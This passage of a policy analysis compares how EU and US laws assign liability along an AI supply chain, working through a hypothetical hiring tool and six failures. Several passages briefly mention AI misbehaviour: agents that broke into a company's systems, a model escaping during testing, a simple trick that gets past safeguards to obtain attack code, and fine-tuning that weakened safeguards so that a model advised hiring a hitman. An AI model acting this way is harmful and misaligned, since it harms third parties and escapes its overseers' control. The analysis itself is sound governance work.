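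Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and creates, changes or increases a danger. The amount of compute used doesn't matter, so a company that removed a model's safeguards could be liable as a manufacturer even if it used only one five-hundredth of the compute threshold in the Commission's one-third rule for model providers. The company might argue that the Commission's rule is the relevant threshold, but that rule comes from guidelines that are not binding and deal with different duties.

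A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product it did not affect. A company that replaces a car's engine could use this defence if the brakes were defective. The defence is harder to use after fine-tuning, because further training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others.

The developer's liability is less certain. Under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a product if it "authorises or consents to" someone else's modification, and it can remain liable for defects that result. An open-weight licence expressly permits modification. The patient could therefore argue that the developer consented to the start-up's fine-tuning. The developer could reply that letting anyone modify a model does not give it control over any particular modification. The developer's reply seems more sensible, but courts have yet to decide the question.

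Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model would probably qualify, and the app company would then be liable for the hobbyist's mistakes as well as its own. A developer such as Moonshot, which requires large hosts to sign a commercial agreement, would struggle to claim the exemption.

### How far lawsuits fill the gaps

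Neither Garcia nor the patient has to show that a model crossed a compute threshold or that a company appears on a list. A claimant can also sue several companies without knowing which of them caused the defect. Under the EU directive, courts can make each liable company pay the full amount and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. This is hard on a company that did little wrong, but the victim doesn't have to work out how much each company in the supply chain was at fault.

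Under the directive, discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial losses do not create liability by themselves, so the hotel chain's rejected applicants would have to rely on another law. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company such as Hugging Face could not claim after OpenAI's agents broke in.

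Causation remains difficult to prove even when the claimant gets help with evidence. Setzer's therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and at trial the defendants could have argued that these had other causes. In the medicine app example, a record of the conversation might prove what the app said but not whether the start-up's training or the original model was responsible. Joint liability makes this less important to the patient, but whoever pays her still has to establish who was responsible before recovering money from the others.

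Contracts affect who finally pays. The directive bars companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person, but a company that builds a small software firm's component into its product can agree not to seek repayment from that firm. If the Polish start-up had such an agreement, the app company would bear the whole cost of a defective model. The start-up would have less reason to test carefully, although the patient could still sue it directly.

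Defendants outside a court's territory can be hard to sue, even within one country. Garcia conceded that Florida's ordinary rules gave the court no authority over the two founders, who were not Florida residents, so she had to argue that they and their company were in effect the same. Conway gave her time to gather evidence on this, but the case settled before the court resolved the question. A developer in Beijing would be even harder to sue. The EU's rule on importers is a practical answer, provided that someone in the EU has imported the model and has the money to pay.

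Suppose the patient's damages come to €600,000 and the start-up has €40,000. If the app company is solvent, she can collect the full amount from it. She may receive only €40,000 if the app company is also bankrupt, the developer denies that the defect was in its model, and the importer is the start-up itself. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases but do not have to. Compulsory insurance for companies that sell AI products for health or for children would help more, though insurers would need a way to estimate the risk.

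Lawsuits are also slow. Garcia's case settled almost two years after her son's death, and a settlement gives other developers little guidance on what to change. The prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful, but it deters a start-up with almost no assets less than it deters Google.

The European Commission proposed a further directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a law that also covers testing and development. Such a law could cover the Hugging Face breach. The AI Act's duties in that case are uncertain, and the product directive gives the company no claim.

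### Ball's proposal to exchange protection for certification

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate frontier companies, proposes limiting developers' liability in exchange for certification. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments license private bodies to set safety and security standards. A developer that chose to be certified by one of these bodies would be protected from tort suits over harm caused by customers' misuse of its models. Torts are civil wrongs such as negligence, as distinct from breaches of particular statutes.

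The private bodies would audit each developer once a year and could withdraw its certificate. The government could revoke a body's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit, gross negligence, or harm to outsiders from a model that escaped during testing. Developers would also still face claims under consumer protection and civil rights statutes.

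Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which do not have to compensate people whom a caller defrauds. The comparison is reasonable for a model that helps someone write a convincing fraudulent email. It is weaker for a model that carries out most of a cyberattack itself, because a telephone does not plan the fraud. Ball also doubts that a single government regulator could keep up with AI, and wants several private bodies to compete and try different methods.

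Garcia's case would probably fall outside the protection, because her son used a companion app much as its makers expected. It would be harder to classify a case in which a customer used a simple trick to get past a model's safeguards and obtain attack code. The victim could call the safeguards defective, and the developer could call the episode misuse. The protection would help developers most in disputes like this, but lawyers would still have to argue about whether the developer had been reckless.

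Competition between certifiers could also lower standards, as critics of Anthropic's draft bill feared. Ball answers that a lax certifier could lose its licence, which would end its clients' protection, so developers would have a reason to choose a strict one. That threat is useful, but a government might hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier used by several of the largest developers.

Victims would lose the most when the person who misused the model is anonymous or has no money. Under the EU directive, by contrast, a manufacturer's liability for a defective product does not shrink because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage. An EU country therefore could not give developers Ball's protection against claims under the directive. An American legislature could reduce victims' losses by requiring certified developers to carry insurance or pay into a compensation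 fund.

Ball's plan also depends on developers wanting protection. Those who expect few successful lawsuits would have little reason to pay for audits, and a Chinese company with no American assets would have even less. Ball acknowledges that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor how their models are used. A certifier would therefore have to refuse these developers or certify them without one of the precautions that justify the protection.

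## One model followed through every regime

Each regime so far covers only part of the supply chain. Applying them all to one hypothetical chain of companies shows who, if anyone, is accountable when something goes wrong.

### The chain and its six failures

Suppose an American developer trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The developer earned $900 million last year and has spent $4 billion on AI development in the past 36 months, so it is a large frontier developer under both California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. A cloud company hosts the model, and a reseller sells access to it. A software firm with twelve employees uses the reseller's fine-tuning service to turn the model into a tool that ranks job applicants. The fine-tuning takes 10^22 operations and costs $10,000. A supermarket chain in Colorado buys the tool and uses it to choose whom to interview.

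In a variant, the developer is abroad, has no American office and lets anyone download the weights. The first five failures below happen in the original chain and the sixth in the variant.

1. The developer's published safety framework promises a test of hacking skill before each release. The developer skips the test to meet a launch date.
2. The software firm's fine-tuning weakens the model's safeguards, and the firm doesn't notice.
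3. The reseller secretly answers some of the firm's requests with a cheaper model.
4. The developer finds a serious flaw and withdraws the version. The cloud company keeps serving it to some customers, without telling the developer.
5. The tool ranks women below equally qualified men.
6. Someone downloads the weights and directs the model, step by step, in writing malware that does $1.2 billion of damage to a power company's equipment.

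The second failure can easily happen by accident. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) cites research in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code began advising unhappy spouses to hire a hitman.

The table shows which party each law names for each failure. If that party fails any of the other three tests for an accountability gap, brackets show whether it is uninformed, unable to fix the problem or hard to reach. A question mark means it is unclear whether the law covers the party or the failure.

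The table is written as if the vetoed and pending bills were law and each regime's territorial conditions were met. The Chinese row holds only if the tool is open to the public, the row for the 12 June letter only if the Commerce Department has sent such a letter about this model, and the product liability row only if failures 2 to 4 injured someone. The order of 2 June 2026 has no row because its framework is voluntary and names nobody.

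| Regime | 1. Skipped test | 2. Harmful fine-tuning | 3. Misstated model | 4. Withdrawn version | 5. Biased hiring | 6. Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer | Developer (uninformed) | Nobody | Developer? (uninformed) | Nobody | Developer (uninformed, unable, hard to reach) |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Developer | Software firm? (uninformed) | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
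| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Developer | Software firm? (uninformed) | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Developer? (uninformed, unable, hard to reach) |
| EU AI Act | Developer | Software firm? (uninformed) | Nobody | Developer (uninformed) | Nobody until December 2027 | Developer (uninformed, unable) |
| China's Interim Measures | Developer? | Software firm (uninformed) | Software firm (uninformed) | Cloud company? | Software firm (uninformed) | Nobody |
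| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Supermarket chain (unable to fix the tool) | Nobody |
| Letter of 12 June 2026 | Developer | Developer? | Nobody | Developer | Nobody | Nobody |
| EU product liability | Nobody | Software firm (uninformed) | Reseller? | Developer (uninformed) | Nobody | Nobody |

Only six of the 48 entries clearly name a party that passes the other three tests, and five of those six concern the skipped test.

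### The skipped test

The skipped test is the easiest failure for these laws to address because the developer knows about it, can still run the test and has assets that regulators can reach. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes and must not mislead the public about doing so. But if the developer had never promised a hacking test, leaving it out might not have broken the Act. The EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them regardless of what they have promised. China's Interim Measures require a security assessment for some public services but do not mention hacking skill.

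A developer that skipped a test would also have a fair chance of going unnoticed under Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act or EU law. Illinois will not require outside audits until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit could come many months after the release. In the EU, the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers only if these fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

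With 9 × 10^25 operations instead, the model would have fallen below all the American compute thresholds in the table, but not the EU's.

### The harmful fine-tuning

Commentators disagree about whether SB 53 covers the software firm. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the Act seems to count the original developer's compute toward the total for a company that fine-tunes the model. On this reading, Airbnb could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a large enough version of Qwen, the Chinese open-weight model, for customer service. Airbnb might not know it had become one, because Qwen's developer, Alibaba, did not disclose how much compute it used. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the Act passed, finds no duties for companies that fine-tune someone else's model.

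The second reading fits the final text better. SB 53 defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the software firm used very little. The FRONTIER Act's definition in the U.S. House bill text omits those words, so that act is more likely to cover the firm.

Even if SB 53 covered the firm, it would achieve little. A small frontier developer's transparency report must list contact details, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but not risks, so the firm could publish a complete report without discovering that it had weakened the safeguards. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, reports under the FRONTIER Act must also cover risk assessments, which would give the firm a reason to check.

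Curl proposes counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. This would spare Airbnb and seems a sensible compromise. Curl expects California's Department of Technology to make the change, but the Act only lets the department recommend new definitions to the legislature.

In the EU, the one-third rule sets the threshold for this model at about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, some 6,700 times the compute the firm used for its training. The Commission could still decide that the weakened safeguards significantly changed the model's risk. From December 2027 the firm will also have duties as the provider of a high-risk hiring tool, however much compute it used.

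Out of Control also raises the concern that a stranger's modification might oblige the original developer to publish a new report. This seems unlikely, because SB 53 requires the report from a developer that deploys the modified version. The answer would be less clear if the original developer ran the fine-tuning service itself.

### The reseller, the host and the employer

Six of the eight regimes don't name a responsible party when the reseller substitutes a cheaper model. Contract and consumer law already forbid selling one product as another, but someone has to notice the substitution. Hadfield points out that an outsider who tests a closed model through an API has difficulty telling which model received the prompt. The software firm may notice only that its tool has become less accurate. In China, the firm would have to display the name of the model it uses and would unknowingly display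 the wrong one.

The withdrawn version is a different problem, because the cloud company knows what it is serving and can stop at once. The US and EU rules on frontier models mostly exclude the company because it did not train the model. For a closed model, a contract will usually cover the company instead. The hosts of Fable 5 switched the model off within hours, although the Commerce Department had addressed its letter only to Anthropic. In the variant, a host that has downloaded the weights may need nothing more from the developer and could keep serving the flawed version indefinitely.

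According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be the only way for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so they would presumably replace letters like the one of 12 June in such cases. An order would have to specify which versions it covers. Under EU law, for example, a developer's own later changes never create a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so the flawed version and its repaired successor are legally the same model.

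Like the hotel chain, the supermarket chain can stop using the tool but can't repair it. Ordinary discrimination law applies to the supermarket chain even if Colorado cannot yet enforce its new law and the EU's duties for hiring tools have not begun.

### The downloaded copy

SB 53 does not cover the attack on the power company, even though the damage exceeded its $1 billion threshold. The Act counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here a person directed every step. The RAISE Act and SB 315 have nearly identical definitions, so they probably exclude the attack too.

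The FRONTIER Act's wider definition includes help with a "cyber weapon" if that help is not publicly available, so the developer would probably have to report the attack. But the bill covers only developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and it's unclear whether a foreign laboratory that gives away its weights does so. The EU could order the developer, through its representative, to withdraw the model, but the attacker would still have its copy.

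SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to take steps against misuse of their models, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes. Such a duty can work before the developer publishes the weights, while the developer can still remove a dangerous skill or cancel the release, but there is little it can do afterwards. Criminal law covers the attacker, but investigators may never identify them.

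### Where the gaps come from

The gap in the fine-tuning case comes mainly from the trigger. The firm did something dangerous with very little compute, and most rules for models depend on how much compute was used. The EU's product liability directive covers the firm because its test is whether a modification created or increased a danger. SB 53's treatment of the power company is also a problem with the trigger, and California could fix it by extending the trigger to attacks that a person directs.

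The choice of who has legal duties causes the gaps for the reseller and the cloud company. The model they sell already meets the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold. Congress could keep the threshold and add a rule that nobody may knowingly misstate which frontier model they supply, or keep serving a version that its developer has withdrawn for safety reasons. The hiring case is a milder example. Colorado puts the duty on the right party to stop the harm, but that party can't repair the tool.

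The downloaded copy would still work whether the law applied to the foreign company, its model, the attacker's use or the model's hacking skill. The unnoticed fine-tuning poses a similar problem, because even if the law names the software firm, the firm will not know what has gone wrong until somebody tests the model.

### Putting the duty on the cheapest preventer

One way to choose between the companies is to ask which could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Lawyers call this company the least-cost avoider. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide published by LawAI, applies this tort law principle to the AI supply chain.

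They suggest starting points for assigning responsibility for three kinds of harm. Developers and deployers should usually be responsible for unpredictable failures, such as invented answers, because they can build protections around the model. Users should usually be responsible for deliberate misuse. For material that is harmful in any setting, such as child sexual abuse images, every company in the chain could be liable for the full damage, so that each has a reason to prevent it.

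The principle is clear for two of the six failures. The reseller can avoid lying without effort, and the cloud company can switch off a version almost as easily. Curl and Rozenshtein note that cloud companies can cut off access in real time, much as banks freeze accounts. But they warn that officials could use this power against companies they dislike, and that close monitoring could expose customers' trade secrets.

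The fine-tuning case is harder. Suppose a safety test costs a small firm $3,000. The cloud company could instead build an automatic test for $400,000 and run it for $50 per customer. With N customers, the cloud company's test is cheaper when:

400,000 + 50N < 3,000N, so N > 135.6

The software firm is the cheapest preventer if the cloud company has 100 such customers, but the cloud company is cheaper if it has 1,000. A legislature would have to guess these costs in advance, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate their own. Curl and Rozenshtein concede that people will reasonably disagree about who the cheapest preventer is. In their example, a model gives false medical advice, and the developer, the company that deployed the model, the platform that carried the advice and the user could each have stopped it.

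The principle may also concentrate the work on a few large firms. If the cloud company did all the testing, small software firms would save money but depend more on that company. If the developer had no legal duty, it might do less to make its safeguards survive fine-tuning, much as in the game that Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari studied.

The party that could most easily prevent a harm may also be beyond the law's reach. In the sixth failure that party is plainly the attacker, who could have chosen not to attack, but a legal duty on an anonymous person does not protect a power company. For the reseller, the difficulty is detection. Curl and Rozenshtein point to research that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, so a regulator that regularly bought access and tested it might achieve more than one that could impose larger fines.

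Such tests would wrongly flag some honest resellers, about six out of 200 at the 3% error rate of the software that researchers used on the unofficial resellers. If the errors were independent, repeating the test on those six would probably clear them all.

### Registers of models and agents

Hadfield proposes a national register of the most advanced models, an idea she first published with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. A developer would have to disclose:

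- the model's size, training compute, and the amount and sources of its training data;
- the tests it had run;
- what it knew about the model's abilities and risks.

The disclosures would go only to the government, and the model would not have to pass any test to be registered. The register would give officials the information they need to decide whether further rules are necessary.

Commercial buyers would also have to check that a model was registered, just as employers check that a worker is allowed to work in the country, and would face penalties if they didn't. This requirement connects the layers of the supply chain more than any other part of the plan. If the government suspended the flawed version's registration, the reseller, the software firm and the supermarket chain would all have to stop paying for it, even if the cloud company kept it running. A foreign developer would have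 to register to sell to American businesses, even though American officials couldn't inspect its offices.

The proposal would do less about the dishonest reseller. The software firm could confirm that the advertised model was registered, but the reseller could still send the firm's requests to another model. Hadfield suggests that buyers might check a model's status at every API call, but this helps only if each response includes proof of which model produced it. Checking once a day would take less work, but a suspended model could stay in use for up to 24 hours.

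Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads weights for its own use should have to check the register. She argues that current open-weight models are considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fall below the proposed threshold, but the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that this is out of date. The register would miss the variant if it left out open-weight models, and even if it included them, it would not stop an attacker, who has no reason to check it.

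The burden on developers would be small, because a careful developer already has the information, but it would be heavier for buyers. A twelve-person firm would need software to check each model and a plan for what to do if one became unavailable overnight. A mistaken suspension could stop thousands of businesses at once, as the Fable 5 order did, so developers would need a quick way to challenge it.

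Some of the work would duplicate what existing or proposed rules require. The EU already requires developers to notify the Commission about systemic-risk models, and China has its own filing requirements. The FRONTIER Act would create a public register of large developers, but it would list companies, not model versions. Adding version numbers to that register would be cheaper than creating another one.

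Hadfield also wants a register of AI agents, because a person who deals with an agent may not know who sent it. If the hiring tool could negotiate pay and sign contracts, an applicant with a complaint would need to know whom to sue. The register would link each agent to a person or company, and the government could cancel the registration of an agent that broke the law. Hadfield thinks agents might eventually need to be able to sue and be sued themselves, as companies can. Registration seems enough for the hiring tool, since the supermarket chain is easy to identify and has money to pay a judgment.

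### Warnings and recalls

A simpler reform would require each company to pass serious warnings to the companies it deals with directly, so nobody would need to identify every company involved. The supermarket chain would tell the software firm about the biased rankings, and the warning would pass through the reseller and the cloud company to the developer. News of a withdrawn version would pass back the same way.

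Short deadlines matter because the delays add up. A warning passes through four steps between the developer and the supermarket chain. If each company has 72 hours to pass it on, the chain may not hear for 12 days. A 24-hour deadline would cut that to four days. For urgent flaws, the developer should also post a public notice, which would also reach people who had downloaded the weights.

A recall duty would require companies to stop supplying the flawed version as well as pass on news of the flaw. The failed Texas bill had such a rule for resellers. A general rule could require hosts and resellers to stop within a day if the flaw was dangerous, and allow perhaps 90 days for less serious flaws so that customers could test a replacement. Without that distinction, a recall could do more damage than the flaw, for example if a hospital lost a useful tool overnight because of a minor error.

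Warnings about bias would need more detail than a pass or fail. Curl and Rozenshtein mention at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which conflict. Suppose the tool selects 40% of the men and 25% of the women, as the hotel chain's did, and 80% of those selected in each group turn out to suit the job. The software firm could truthfully report that its selections are equally reliable for both sexes, and the supermarket chain that men are much more likely to get an interview. Each should have to send the numbers with its conclusion.

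These duties would produce many duplicate reports. If 300 employers noticed the same fault, the developer could receive 300 reports of it, and the reseller and cloud company would have to handle them too. Letting the cloud company combine similar reports would help. Small firms would also need someone to read warnings and act on them at weekends, so they should have to report only serious faults and use a short standard form.

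Companies may also avoid writing down what they know if the report could later help someone sue them, as Google's internal research helped Garcia. A law could bar claimants from using a company's promptly issued warning as an admission of fault. Claimants could still use the underlying facts, so the warning would not protect the company from liability for the fault itself.

### A default duty holder

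A law can name someone else in advance for cases where the company that ought to act is unknown, bankrupt or abroad, as SB 1047 did for fine-tuned models. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the original developer would have stayed responsible for any modified version below the bill's fine-tuning thresholds. The developer would clearly have been responsible for the $10,000 fine-tune.

Making the developer responsible by default has a weakness, because the developer may know nothing about the change. Out of Control makes this objection to holding developers responsible for strangers' modifications under SB 53, and it is strongest for open weights, where the modifier may be anonymous. A default rule for developers is reasonable when they, or hosts under contract with them, run the fine-tuning service and can inspect the results. For downloaded weights, the default duty would work better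 if it fell on the first company to sell the model, or a product containing it, in the country. The EU similarly places the duty on the builder when a developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the builder uses its model there anyway.

That company could be the twelve-person software firm, which could not reconstruct how a foreign laboratory had trained the model. Even a $3,000 safety test would add 30% to the cost of its fine-tuning. A strict default rule would therefore push small firms towards closed models from large companies that could take over the duties for them. The default holder should have to do only what it can: give its name and address, test its own changes, pass on warnings and stop selling the product when a regulator tells it to. For anything it had not changed, it could rely on a test by the developer or host, which would avoid paying for the same test twice.

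A default holder can answer complaints about products, but the sixth failure may not involve a product, because the attacker ran the downloaded copy alone. The law can then arrange compensation at most. Curl and Rozenshtein mention compulsory insurance and an industry-wide fund, modelled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents. A fund could pay for the power company's damaged equipment even if nobody identified the attacker. However, the foreign developer might contribute nothing, and the companies that did pay would be covering the risks of a competitor's model.
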